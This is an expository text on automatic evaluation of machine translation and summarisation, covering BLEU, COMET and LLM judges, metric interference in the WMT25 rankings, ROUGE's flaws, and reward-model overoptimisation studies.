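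estimate = H + λ × (M_unrated − M_rated)

Here H is the average difference between the systems in the human ratings. M_rated and M_unrated are the average differences in the metric's scores on the 100 rated sentences and on the 800 others, and λ sets how much weight the metric gets. If the metric always favours one system by the same amount, that bias appears in both M terms and cancels out. The researchers can use the remaining difference to tell whether the 100 sentences happened to be unusually favourable to one system.

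A poor metric therefore does little harm in this method, but it saves few human ratings. When there are many unrated sentences, the share of ratings saved is roughly the square of the correlation between differences in the metric's scores and differences in human ratings. A correlation of 0.3 saves about 9% of the ratings, and one of 0.6 saves about 36%. In tests on WMT data, adding BLEU to the human ratings made comparisons more precise. MetricX, a metric trained on human judgments, improved precision much more.

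## Learned translation metrics and the 2025 ranking that human judges changed

A *learned metric* is a model trained to score outputs. For translation, researchers usually train one on the human ratings that WMT has collected, so that it predicts the rating a person would give. BLEU gave no credit for "will not attend" where the reference had "would boycott", but a model that has learned from large amounts of text how people use the two phrases can treat them as near equivalents.

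COMET is the best known of these metrics. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, describe the 2022 version, COMET-22. It builds on XLM-RoBERTa, a language model trained on text in about a hundred languages, which converts a passage into a list of numbers called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings tend to get similar embeddings, even across languages. COMET-22 computes embeddings of the source text, the translation and the reference, and a small network turns them into a score:

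score = g(e(source), e(translation), e(reference))

Here e is the language model and g is the small network. Training adjusts both to bring the scores close to human ratings from the WMT competitions of 2017 to 2019 and one other collection. CometKiwi was trained on the same ratings but compares the translation only with the source. Scoring without a reference is called *quality estimation*.

Google's MetricX starts from a larger language model, which in the 2025 version has 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It predicts how bad the errors are, so a lower score is better, and its hybrid versions work with or without a reference. GEMBA needs no training on ratings. It uses prompts to have a general-purpose language model assess a translation, which makes it an *LLM judge*. In the variant that WMT used in 2025, the prompt names the target language, and the model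 gives a score from 0 to 100 without a reference.

Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, explain why the organisers used metrics both with and without a reference. Metrics with a reference usually agree better with people when the reference is good, and metrics without one are less affected by its faults. The organisers also tested whether CometKiwi, a quality estimation metric, would reward a system for copying the source instead of translating it, since a copy has exactly the right meaning. Copying lowered the score. Human translations averaged 0.55, texts that were half copy and half human translation scored 0.38, and plain copies scored 0.23.

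The report on WMT's 2022 comparison of metrics, subtitled *Stop Using BLEU*, argued that neural metrics were better and more robust. By 2025, WMT's automatic ranking did not use BLEU. The organisers relied on learned metrics and LLM judges, except for Bhojpuri and Maasai. Nobody had established that the newer metrics worked for those two languages, so they used chrF++, which counts matching runs of characters and words.

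### Three ways a metric enters a system

Because quality estimation needs no reference, developers can apply it to any translated text, including possible training data. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Gemma 2B, on four sets of 80,000 translated examples from a pool of 10 million. They drew one set at random. The other three contained the examples that scored highest on CometKiwi, MetricX and xCOMET (a later relative of COMET), respectively.

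Filtering the training data with CometKiwi raised English–Chinese BLEU from 21.70 to 26.16 and improved every other score. But on each of the three filtering metrics, the model trained on that metric's selection scored best. A developer who evaluated with only one of them would have concluded that that metric was also the best filter.

A developer can also use a metric to choose among several outputs. In *reranking*, the system translates the same passage many times with some randomness, and a quality estimation metric picks the highest-scoring version. *Minimum Bayes risk decoding* (MBR) does something similar with a metric that needs a reference. It treats the candidates as references for one another:

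1. The system generates a pool of candidate translations. Pombal and colleagues used 20.
2. The program scores one candidate against each of the others, as if each were a human reference, and averages the results.
3. It does the same for every candidate and outputs the one with the highest average.

With three candidates, the scores might look like this:

| Candidate | Scored against A | Scored against B | Scored against C | Average |
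|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.8 | – | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.7 | – | 0.60 |

The program outputs B, which is the most similar to the rest. "Risk" here means expected loss. If the candidates are a fair sample of the possible good translations, the one with the highest average score also has the lowest expected loss. The method works on new text because it needs no human reference, but it takes a lot of computation, since 20 candidates require 380 comparisons. Eleven of the 36 teams that entered WMT25 reported using it.

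The third use is as a reward in training. In *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), the model produces a group of translations of one passage, and the metric gives each a reward r. The training program then computes

advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

and makes translations with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. Over many passages, the model learns to produce whatever the metric scores highly. This can bring real improvements. The *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* include a method called Direct Quality Optimization, which uses a quality estimation model in place of human preferences. Human evaluation confirmed the gains, and they extended to languages that the extra training had left out.

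### Choosing translations by COMET

Metric interference occurs when the same metric, or a related one, then evaluates the finished system. Pombal and colleagues measured how much it distorts the scores by choosing English–Chinese outputs from Tower-v2 7B, a language model specialised in translation, in different ways. The baseline was *greedy decoding*, in which the model always continues with the most probable next piece of text. BLEURT in the table is another learned metric.

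| Output chosen by | BLEU | chrF | COMET | BLEURT | MetricX (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 44.46 | 43.23 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 1.40 |
| MBR with COMET | 40.21 | 39.75 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 1.30 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 39.14 | 38.91 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 1.29 |
| MBR with BLEU | 44.34 | 42.99 | 87.17 | 72.79 | 1.43 |

Choosing translations by COMET raised the average COMET score by more than a point and lowered BLEU by more than four points. Earlier research suggests that when two ordinary systems differ by that much in COMET, people favour the higher-scoring one more than 90% of the time. Translations can score lower on BLEU without being worse, and people have repeatedly preferred MBR output to greedy output. Some of the COMET gain therefore probably reflects better translations, but we can't tell how much from these averages.

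To separate the two, Pombal and colleagues looked at individual passages. They first compared the 7B model with the 70B version, both using greedy decoding, so no metric influenced the improvement. COMET and chrF agreed on which translation was better in more than 70% of cases. They then compared greedy decoding with COMET-guided MBR decoding. Agreement fell to about 63%, and in roughly a third of cases COMET rose while chrF fell. Passages whose chrF score didn't change gained almost two COMET points on average. The same inflation appeared when they compared COMET with human ratings from WMT's 2024 competition.

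Developers often try to avoid the problem by tuning on one metric and reporting another. This works only if the two metrics don't share errors, but most learned metrics have similar designs and training data. COMET and BLEURT scores on single passages had a correlation of 0.75, and MBR decoding with BLEURT also inflated COMET scores relative to chrF, though less than MBR decoding with COMET did.

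Pombal and colleagues proposed a correction called MintAdjust, which predicts a translation's COMET score from its scores on four other metrics. It learns to do this from translations that no metric has influenced. Suppose an output selected using COMET has a COMET score of 88, but its other four scores normally go with a COMET score of 85. MintAdjust replaces the 88 with 85. The predictor is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and it needs no human ratings.

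They tested it on Tower-v2's entry in the 2024 competition, which had used MBR with COMET. That entry came first in every language pair by automatic metrics but not by human judgment. The test measured *soft pairwise accuracy*, which compares how confident the metric and the human ratings are about each pair of systems:

credit for a pair = 1 − |p_human − p_metric|

Each p is the p-value from a statistical test of whether one system is better than the other. If the human ratings give 0.02 and the metric gives 0.50, the metric scores 0.52 for that pair.

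MintAdjust improved only very slightly on uncorrected COMET, scoring 0.8278 against 0.8277 over all pairs that included Tower-v2, and 0.6846 against 0.6775 in comparisons with the strongest rivals. A version that used only reference-based metrics and was trained on all the other systems reached 0.8656, but Pombal and colleagues found that combination by trying several on the same data. MetricX and xCOMET were slightly less accurate than uncorrected COMET, even though Tower-v2 had used COMET to choose its output.

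### Reward models and true quality

Chatbot developers train on scores from *reward models*. A reward model learns from human judgments which answers people prefer, then takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. CometKiwi likewise learns from human ratings, and it scores a translation given the source text. Gehrmann (2025) argues in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that the two are the same kind of tool and differ mainly in whether developers use the score for training or for evaluation, and that the two research communities work mostly apart and repeat each other's mistakes.

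If so, experiments on reward models also apply to metrics. The most detailed early one is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). Tracking true quality while a system optimised an imperfect proxy for it would have required people to rate an enormous number of answers, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on its preferences and then optimised a language model against each proxy. The proxy's score kept rising, but the large model's score, called the gold score, rose at first and then fell.

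They measured how far optimisation had moved the model by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised model's answers and the original model's. The divergence is zero when the two models give the same answers with the same probabilities, and it grows as they differ. Two formulas fit the gold score R, measured from its starting value:

choosing the best of n answers: R = d(α − βd)

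reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. In the first formula, α is the initial gain per unit of distance and β determines how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. In the second formula, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

Reranking translations with a quality estimation metric means choosing the best of n candidates, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which grows slowly with n. Choosing from 20 candidates gives d ≈ 1.4. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the peak would be at d = 2, or about 150 candidates, and the gain wouldn't disappear until d = 4, or more than 20 million candidates. Reranking a small pool is therefore unlikely to go far past the peak unless the metric is poor, but reinforcement learning can move a model much further.

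Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more comparisons, gave higher peak gold scores. Developers often add a penalty on distance from the original model as a safeguard, but at a given distance it gave no better gold score than stopping early. The study's main weakness is that its gold score also came from a model, so it doesn't capture the errors that human raters make.

Coste and colleagues (2023) tested one remedy in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They scored each answer with several reward models and optimised a cautious combination, such as the lowest score. In their setup, this almost eliminated the decline when choosing the best of n. In *Helping or Herding?*, however, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles reduced the problem but left the errors that all their members shared. Switching from COMET to BLEURT has the same limitation. Rafailov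 and colleagues (2024) found a similar rise and fall in methods that train directly on human preferences without a separate reward model.

### The WMT25 ranking

WMT's 2025 competition compared 60 systems. The teams had submitted 36, and the organisers added 24 language models and online services. People couldn't rate so many systems in every language pair, so the organisers first ranked them with an automatic score called AutoRank. For most pairs it combined GEMBA with two different language models, MetricX, xCOMET and CometKiwi. For each metric, the organisers rescaled a system's average score x:

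z = (x − median) / (highest score − 25th percentile)

They averaged z over the metrics and rescaled the result so that the best system scored 1 and the worst scored the total number of systems. Using the 25th percentile instead of the lowest score kept one very poor system from compressing all the other scores into a narrow range.

The organisers also used AutoRank to choose which systems human judges would evaluate. They took the top eight entries from the size-limited track, which was open to models with published weights and at most 20 billion parameters, then added the best remaining systems until they had about 18 per language pair. They published the automatic ranking in August 2025 as *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), warning that it might favour systems that used reranking or MBR.

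Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter system built on Tencent's Hunyuan model, ranked first under AutoRank in every language pair except English–Bhojpuri. But in the human evaluation, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's general-purpose language model, reached the top group in 14 of the 16 pairs. In most pairs, annotators marked the errors in each passage as minor or major, then scored the passage from 0 to 100. The table gives Shy-hunyuan-MT's results in six of the pairs where it ranked first under AutoRank. The ranks are ranges because some differences weren't statistically significant, and they count the human translation as an entry where there was one.

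| From English to | Shy-hunyuan-MT's human score | Its rank with people | Best other system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | −2.5 | 1–3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, −2.7 |
| Italian | 78.7 | 1–4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 79.4 |
| Czech | 87.1 | 2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 88.7 |
| Estonian | 70.3 | 5–6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 78.8 |
| Japanese | 79.9 | 8–12 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 85.8 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 11–16 | GPT-4.1, 77.0 |

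The Korean scores are negative because their annotators used a different scheme, which generally subtracts one point for a minor error and five for a major one.

Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the system's training may explain the gap. Its developers had used GRPO with two rewards: a larger version of xCOMET, and GEMBA running on the language model DeepSeek V3. AutoRank included metrics closely related to both. The organisers had included GEMBA partly to reduce the bias towards systems that rerank their output, but some participants had used it directly as a reward. Other systems that used metrics in training or reranking also dropped in the ranking when people judged them.

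This explanation is plausible, but the competition couldn't test it, because nobody entered a version of Shy-hunyuan-MT trained without those rewards. The closest thing to a controlled comparison involves Command A, Cohere's 111-billion-parameter model. The organisers entered the plain model, and a team entered a version with further training, MBR and extra reasoning. People rated both in eight language pairs. The adapted version had the better human score in six, so the additions usually helped. But it had the better AutoRank in all eight, including the two where people saw no improvement. From English to Czech, the human score rose from 76.4 to 82.6. From Czech to German, AutoRank improved from 4.8 to 2.1 while the human score fell from 86.8 to 85.6.

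The eighth pair was English to Egyptian Arabic, where the adapted version's human score fell from 74.0 to 34.6. Arabic speakers write most formal texts in Modern Standard Arabic, while Egyptian Arabic is an everyday spoken variety with its own vocabulary and grammar. Systems were supposed to translate into Egyptian, but many produced Modern Standard Arabic. Kocmi and colleagues point out that quality estimation metrics would probably miss this error, since their input usually doesn't specify the target language. A fluent and accurate translation into Modern Standard Arabic could therefore get an excellent automatic score but a score near zero from an annotator who expected Egyptian.

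That is probably why Shy-hunyuan-MT scored 3.2. Eight other systems also scored below 4, including an online translation service and a small general-purpose model that the organisers added. GPT-4.1 scored 77.0, although it was well down the automatic ranking. The Egyptian result is strong evidence that the metrics had a blind spot. It is only weak evidence that training on metrics damaged the translations, because systems could fail in the same way without such training.

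The Maasai result is also hard to explain by interference. AutoRank used only chrF++ for Maasai and still ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT first, while human judges ranked it sixth. These human ratings deserve little weight, since even the human translation scored only 9.6 and the annotators rarely agreed with one another.

Shy-hunyuan-MT was still a very good system. It was the best entry in the size-limited track in 10 language pairs, and it tied for first place overall in Korean and Italian. Human judges scored its English to Russian translations 80.2, against 73.6 for DeepSeek V3, which has almost a hundred times as many parameters. Training on its rewards may well have improved it. One finished system is a single point on Gao, Schulman and Hilton's curve, so the results can't show whether its developers had trained past the peak. Relying on metrics also didn't always mislead teams. Human judges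 ranked Algharb first for English to Chinese, and it had used both MBR and quality estimation.

The human ratings also had faults. Serbian is written in both Cyrillic and Latin letters, but some annotators marked every word as wrong when a system used Latin letters, and scored such passages from 10 to 90. For English to Japanese, the official annotators ranked the human translation first with 89.2. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had other professional translators rate a selection of the same material one translation at a time, and the human translation came fifth of ten. These differences can change the order of systems of similar quality, but they're far too small to explain a drop from first place to 3.2 out of 100.

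### How the metrics fared in 2025 and 2026

Lavie and colleagues compared 48 metrics with the 2025 human ratings. LLM judges were best at identifying the better of two systems. For single passages, the best metrics were YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore, three older methods that need a reference translation. YiSi-1 and BERTScore compare embeddings of individual words, and none of the three was trained on human ratings.

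Lavie and colleagues called the result surprising and said it needed more analysis. In earlier years, trained metrics had done well on single passages. The 2025 texts were harder and came in longer pieces, and several of the languages were new, so conditions may have differed from those the metrics were trained on. The metrics also often disagreed with one another. When Kocmi and colleagues ranked the systems' translations of each passage and divided the rankings into tenths, two of AutoRank's metrics placed the same translation at least six tenths apart in 24% of cases.

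WMT (2026) announced that people would rate every entry in that year's competition except obviously broken ones. The organisers would no longer use automatic metrics to choose which entries reached the human evaluation, and they dropped the preliminary automatic ranking. To keep the cost down, they planned to show annotators translations from the weaker systems less and less often as ratings came in.

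Annotators would also see three translations at once, following a protocol that Zouhar and colleagues had tested on English–Japanese. In that test, showing three translations instead of one cut the average time per passage from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds and the average disagreement between two annotators from 20 to 17 points. A strong translation on the screen lowered the scores of the others, but only very slightly.

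The 2026 metrics findings are subtitled *Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators*, according to the programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26*. Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues had found something similar in *CompactQE*, where LLM judges with fewer than 30 billion parameters agreed with human judgments of whole systems better than the traditional neural metrics did. In *Hy-MT3* (2026), Tencent's Hunyuan team reproduces some of the official WMT26 results, averaged over eight language pairs. The first column below shows how closely each metric tracked human ratings of differences between translations of the same passage, and the second shows soft pairwise accuracy for whole systems. SpBLEU is BLEU with a standard way of splitting text in any language.

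| Metric | Single passages | Whole systems |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash as judge | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| COMET-22 | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| spBLEU | 0.566 | 0.885 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.540 | 0.822 |
| CometKiwi-22 | 0.426 | 0.724 |

The strongest LLM judges were now also ahead on single passages, but one LLM judge, a version of GEMBA that used the older Llama 3.3 70B, scored only 0.510. For whole systems, chrF and even spBLEU did better than COMET-22 and xCOMET. These results are only loosely comparable with those from 2025, because the passage-level measure and the references were different. The references that WMT (2026) supplied were machine translations that people had edited or a program had selected, and some language pairs had no references.

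Tencent's team also built an LLM judge, TransRubric, which checks a translation against a list of error types. They had ten annotators with degrees in English score 651 translations between Chinese and English, then compared the annotators' scores and TransRubric's with scores that translation experts had revised. TransRubric picked the better of two translations 59.9% of the time, against an average of 54.7% for the annotators, and only three of the ten did better than TransRubric. Its scores for the same translation varied by about 3 points from run to run, while the annotators' scores varied by about 16 from person to person. A single annotator is therefore a fairly low standard for a metric to beat.

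The team uses TransRubric as the main score for its own translation models and also wants it to guide their development. Using it for both would expose it to metric interference, which can affect LLM judges too. When Pombal and colleagues chose Chinese–English translations with an LLM judge called Prometheus 2, the average score it gave rose from 3.54 to 4.06. The COMET score fell from 81.58 to 80.78, and the score from the other LLM judge in the experiment improved only slightly.

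## ROUGE and news summarisation

Two people who summarise the same article may disagree about which facts to include as well as how to word them, so a metric for summaries has to allow for more valid answers than a metric for translations. From 2001 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested summarisation systems every year at the Document Understanding Conferences (DUC), where human judges assessed the output. Assessing summaries by hand on a large scale would have taken more than 3,000 hours.

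BLEU offered a cheaper alternative to human evaluation of translations, and in 2004 Chin-Yew Lin applied the same idea to summaries. His package of scores, ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation), counts the words and phrases a summary shares with human-written references. Lin checked the scores against the human judgments from DUC. ROUGE became the default metric for summaries, and researchers later used it for other tasks, such as question answering.

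### ROUGE-N and ROUGE-L

ROUGE-N counts matching n-grams. BLEU divides the matches by the number of n-grams in the output, but the original ROUGE-N divides them by the number in the reference:

ROUGE-N recall = matching n-grams / n-grams in the reference

Recall suited DUC because its rules limited the length of a summary, to 75 characters in one 2004 task. Without a limit, a system can raise its recall simply by writing more. Researchers therefore usually report F1, the F-score that weights precision and recall equally, which works out as

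ROUGE-N F1 = 2 × matching n-grams / (n-grams in the output + n-grams in the reference)

ROUGE-1 counts matching single words, and ROUGE-2 counts matching pairs of consecutive words. ROUGE-L uses the *longest common subsequence*, the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The calculation is otherwise the same, with the length of this subsequence replacing the number of matching n-grams and the number of words in each text replacing its total number of n-grams.

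Suppose the reference is "The council approved the new bridge on Monday". One system copies that sentence from the article but gets a word wrong, and another paraphrases it correctly. All three sentences have eight words, so each system's precision equals its recall and its F1.

| Summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council rejected the new bridge on Monday | 7/8 = 0.88 | 5/7 = 0.71 | 7/8 = 0.88 |
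| Councillors voted on Monday to build the bridge | 4/8 = 0.50 | 1/7 = 0.14 | 2/8 = 0.25 |

The false summary scores higher than the paraphrase on all three metrics. Only one of its eight words, "rejected", fails to match the reference, and a harmless synonym would lower the scores by the same amount. The paraphrase does especially badly on ROUGE-L because it puts "on Monday" before "the bridge". Both phrases match the reference, but in the wrong order, so ROUGE-L counts only one of them.

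### The opening of the article

Neural networks needed far more examples than DUC could supply, and the CNN/Daily Mail dataset provided them. Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, trace it to a 2015 question-answering collection that other researchers adapted for summarisation a year later. It pairs news articles with the bullet-point highlights the two websites published with them. The highlights, joined into a paragraph, serve as the reference summary. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, used 287,113 articles for training and 11,490 for testing.

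The standard baseline, *lead-3*, takes the first three sentences of the article as the summary. It had a ROUGE-1 score of 39.2 (researchers multiply ROUGE scores by 100, as they do with BLEU). *Abstractive* models write their own sentences, and the best earlier one in Paulus and colleagues' comparison scored only 35.46. An *extractive* model, which selects sentences from the article, scored 39.6.

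Lead-3 does well because journalists put the most newsworthy facts first. For *Neural Text Summarization*, Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019) asked people to mark the important sentences in 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles. Nearly 60% of the important information was in the first third of the article, and about 15% was in the last third.

Kryściński and colleagues also compared 13 recent systems. The best had a ROUGE-1 score of 41.59, only 1.35 points above the 40.24 of lead-3, which simply copies the first three sentences of the article. Five of the 13 scored below lead-3. When they used those three sentences as the reference instead of the highlights, the systems scored between 52 and 79. The systems' summaries had much more in common with the opening of the article than with the highlights they were supposed to match.

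The Lead-3 baseline scored 39.2, 40.24 and 39.94 in three comparisons. Its rule was the same each time, but researchers had prepared the text differently. Paulus and colleagues warned that this made some published results hard to compare. A one-point difference matters when the best system beats the baseline by little more than that.

Copying from the top of the article was a sensible strategy because a system couldn't predict which facts a particular journalist had picked for the highlights. In another of Kryściński and colleagues' experiments, people summarised articles of about 17 sentences and marked the sentences they had drawn on. At least three of the five annotators agreed on an average of only 0.63 sentences per article. Copying the article's words was also safer than paraphrasing, because the journalist might have reused them.

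Systems did copy more from the articles than the journalists had. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) measured the share of a summary's two-word sequences that also appear in the article. It was 36.8% for the journalists' highlights and 68.8% for summaries by T5, a Google model trained on those highlights. T5 was trained to predict the highlights word by word, not to maximise ROUGE, so the metric didn't directly cause its copying. But because ROUGE is based on matching words, it gave researchers little reason to object to the copying.

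### Training on the score

Paulus and colleagues tested what happens when a system trains on ROUGE directly. Their model read an article and wrote a summary one word at a time. In ordinary training, such a model is given the reference summary up to some point and learns to make the next word more probable. The words before the next one are always correct, so the model doesn't learn to continue from its own mistakes. It also learns to reproduce one wording even though others would be acceptable.

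The alternative was reinforcement learning with ROUGE-L as the reward. For each article the model produces two summaries, one by greedy decoding and one, the *sampled* summary, by choosing words at random according to their probabilities. Training then reduces

loss = (r_greedy − r_sampled) × log p(sampled summary)

where r is the ROUGE-L score. If the sampled summary scores higher, the bracket is negative, and the model reduces the loss by making that summary more probable. If it scores lower, the model makes it less probable. A third version of the model minimised a weighted sum of this loss and the ordinary one.

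For 100 test articles, five people rated each summary from 1 to 10 for readability and relevance, without knowing which version had written it.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |
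| Lead-3 (no training) | 39.2 | 15.7 | 35.5 | – | – |

Training only on the reward raised ROUGE-1 by almost three points and cut readability by more than a third. One article was about the racing driver Jenson Button, who missed a Grand Prix because his car failed. The reward-only summary began with two good sentences and then broke into fragments, ending "In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." It scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.58 for the ordinary model's summary and 44.00 for the mixed model's.

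The F1 formula suggests why stray words like these could raise a summary's score. If the score is F, adding a word raises the expected score whenever the word's chance of adding a match is greater than F/2. At a ROUGE-L score of 0.39, a chance of about one in five is enough. Common words such as "in" and "and" could easily meet that threshold near the end of a summary, whether or not they form a sentence. When Paulus and colleagues used ROUGE-2 as the reward instead, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length, often stopping mid-sentence.

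The mixed version shows that ROUGE can also be useful in training. People rated it above the ordinary model on both qualities, and its ROUGE scores were higher. The ordinary loss kept the sentences readable while the reward improved the choice of content. However, neither rating directly measured whether a summary was true. In the Button example, the mixed model wrote that Button "was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain", which makes no sense and doesn't match the article.

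Paulus and colleagues openly reported the drop in readability and concluded that ROUGE should not be the only metric a summarisation model optimises. Yet in their abstract they give the model's score as 41.16 and then say that human evaluation found its summaries to be of higher quality. Those results come from different versions of the model. The version that scored 41.16 was the least readable of the three, and the one people liked best scored 39.87.

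### ROUGE and human ratings

Researchers had established that ROUGE agreed with human judgments on the older DUC systems. Kryściński and colleagues checked this on the 13 newer ones, using ordinary English speakers' ratings of relevance, fluency, coherence and consistency (whether the summary agrees with the article). The Pearson correlations between ROUGE and these ratings were only 0.03 to 0.08. Comparing the rankings of the systems instead of the raw scores gave correlations of about 0.3. Adding up to nine more references, which should have accounted for a wider range of valid summaries, didn't improve the correlations.

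Some of that disagreement may have been the raters' fault. *SummEval*, by Fabbri and colleagues, compared crowd workers' ratings of 16 systems' summaries of 100 articles with those of three experts who had written about summarisation. The two groups' ratings were almost uncorrelated. Crowd workers tended to give a summary similar marks for every quality, and they marked one summary down for factual errors when its actual fault was repeated phrases. Even the experts disagreed widely until a second round, in which they could see one another's scores and revise their own. Low agreement between ROUGE and untrained raters is therefore weak evidence against ROUGE.

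Fabbri and colleagues used *Kendall's tau* to compare the metrics with the experts' ratings. Tau is the share of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders, so a tau of 0.4 means that the rankings agree on 70% of pairs. The metrics had 11 reference summaries per article.

| Measure | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
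| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| ROUGE-3 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| chrF | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Average length of copied passages | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

ROUGE-L, which Paulus and colleagues had used as a reward, was among the weakest metrics. It matched the experts' relevance judgements on 62% of pairs, when guessing would give 50%. ChrF, a translation metric, matched their judgements of relevance and coherence better than any form of ROUGE did.

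ROUGE-3's high correlation with consistency may reflect how much systems copy, not an ability to detect false statements. The bottom row of the table shows that the average length of the passages a system copies, which can be measured without a reference, predicts consistency almost as well. Systems that copy long passages rarely make things up, and those passages also share more three-word runs with the references. Fabbri and colleagues thought the correlation might arise this way. If so, it would weaken once systems began to paraphrase accurately.

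*SummEval* included a 2018 model by Kryściński and others that extended Paulus and colleagues' design and rewarded new wording. Its ROUGE-L score was 37.30, against 36.06 for lead-3. The experts gave it the lowest average of all the systems on all four qualities, including 2.28 out of 5 for coherence, where lead-3 got 4.16. The reward for new wording, rather than ROUGE, may explain part of these low ratings. But a researcher who looked only at ROUGE-L would have thought the system better than lead-3.

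Experts also liked Lead-3 summaries, which consist of an article's first three sentences, so ROUGE's preference for the opening was not entirely a flaw in the metric. Only systems built on large language models pretrained on general text, such as T5, BART and Pegasus, beat Lead-3 on relevance. The problem lay partly in the choice of news, where the first three sentences already give a decent summary, as they would not for a book or a legal document.

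ROUGE's most serious flaw was that it did not measure factual accuracy. Kryściński and colleagues read 200 summaries by abstractive models and found factual inconsistencies in 60 of them. One article described how a teacher, Brady Olson, had tackled a student who opened fire at a school. Most of the words in the summary were right, but it said that Olson had opened fire. *What Have We Achieved on Text Summarization?* (2020) compared ROUGE precision with a human score based on counting errors and found correlations between 0.06 and 0.22, depending on the version of ROUGE.

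### Training on human preferences instead

If ROUGE was a poor target, researchers could try to build a better one from human judgments. Stiennon and colleagues, at OpenAI, collected about 65,000 comparisons in which people chose the better of two summaries of a post on the discussion site Reddit. They trained a reward model r on these choices, so that

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

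A difference of 1 in reward corresponds to a 73% chance that the higher-scoring summary is preferred. They then used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write summaries with high rewards, with a penalty for output that differed too much from the original model's.

People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to the Reddit authors' own summaries 61% of the time. They preferred summaries from a model about ten times as large, trained without it, 43% of the time. Part of the gain came from longer summaries. With length held constant, the preference for the human-feedback models over the authors' summaries fell by about five percentage points.

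To compare the two targets, Stiennon and colleagues had the same starting model write up to 2,048 summaries of each post, then kept the one with the highest ROUGE score or the highest reward. As the number of candidates grew, human preference for the ROUGE choices peaked earlier and at a much lower level than for the reward model's choices, and it fell faster. The posts came from Reddit rather than the news, but one reason for the result applies to any task. ROUGE is highest when a summary is identical to the reference, so a system that maximised it would only reproduce the reference, whereas a reward model can give a better summary a higher score.

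ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved. When Stiennon and colleagues compared pairs of summaries by the same model, trained without human feedback, ROUGE matched people's preferences about 57% of the time. For pairs by a model trained on human feedback, it matched them about 50% of the time, no better than chance. The larger reward model still matched people's preferences on 62% of those pairs.

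The reward model also had faults. When people improved a summary by making it longer, the larger reward model scored the new version higher 89% of the time, about as often as human judges preferred it. When the improvement made the summary shorter, the model scored it higher only 66% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time. The model also sometimes gave a higher score to a post's title written twice than to the title written once. When summaries were optimised past a certain point against an early version of the reward model, people liked them less as the predicted reward rose. Gao, Schulman and Hilton later measured this pattern in detail.

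### When people preferred the low scorers

By 2022 a developer could get a summary by asking a language model for one. *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared BRIO and T0 with a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that follows written instructions. BRIO was trained on the references in each dataset and had the best published ROUGE scores. T0 was trained on many tasks, including summarisation on these datasets. The study used three-sentence summaries for CNN articles and one-sentence summaries for BBC articles. The BBC references come from XSum, a dataset that uses an article's opening sentence as its summary.

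Three people compared all three summaries of each article and chose the best and the worst, with ties allowed. The percentages show how often a majority chose each system.

| System | ROUGE-L, CNN | Best, CNN | Worst, CNN | ROUGE-L, BBC | Best, BBC | Worst, BBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRIO | 31.4 | 36% | 24% | 41.0 | 20% | 56% |
| T0 | 28.5 | 8% | 67% | 35.8 | 30% | 29% |
| GPT-3 | 24.7 | 58% | 9% | 20.6 | 57% | 15% |

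For the BBC, people ranked the systems in the exact reverse of their order by ROUGE score. GPT-3's ROUGE scores were even lower than those earlier research had reported for lead-3, so a researcher choosing systems by ROUGE would have rejected it.

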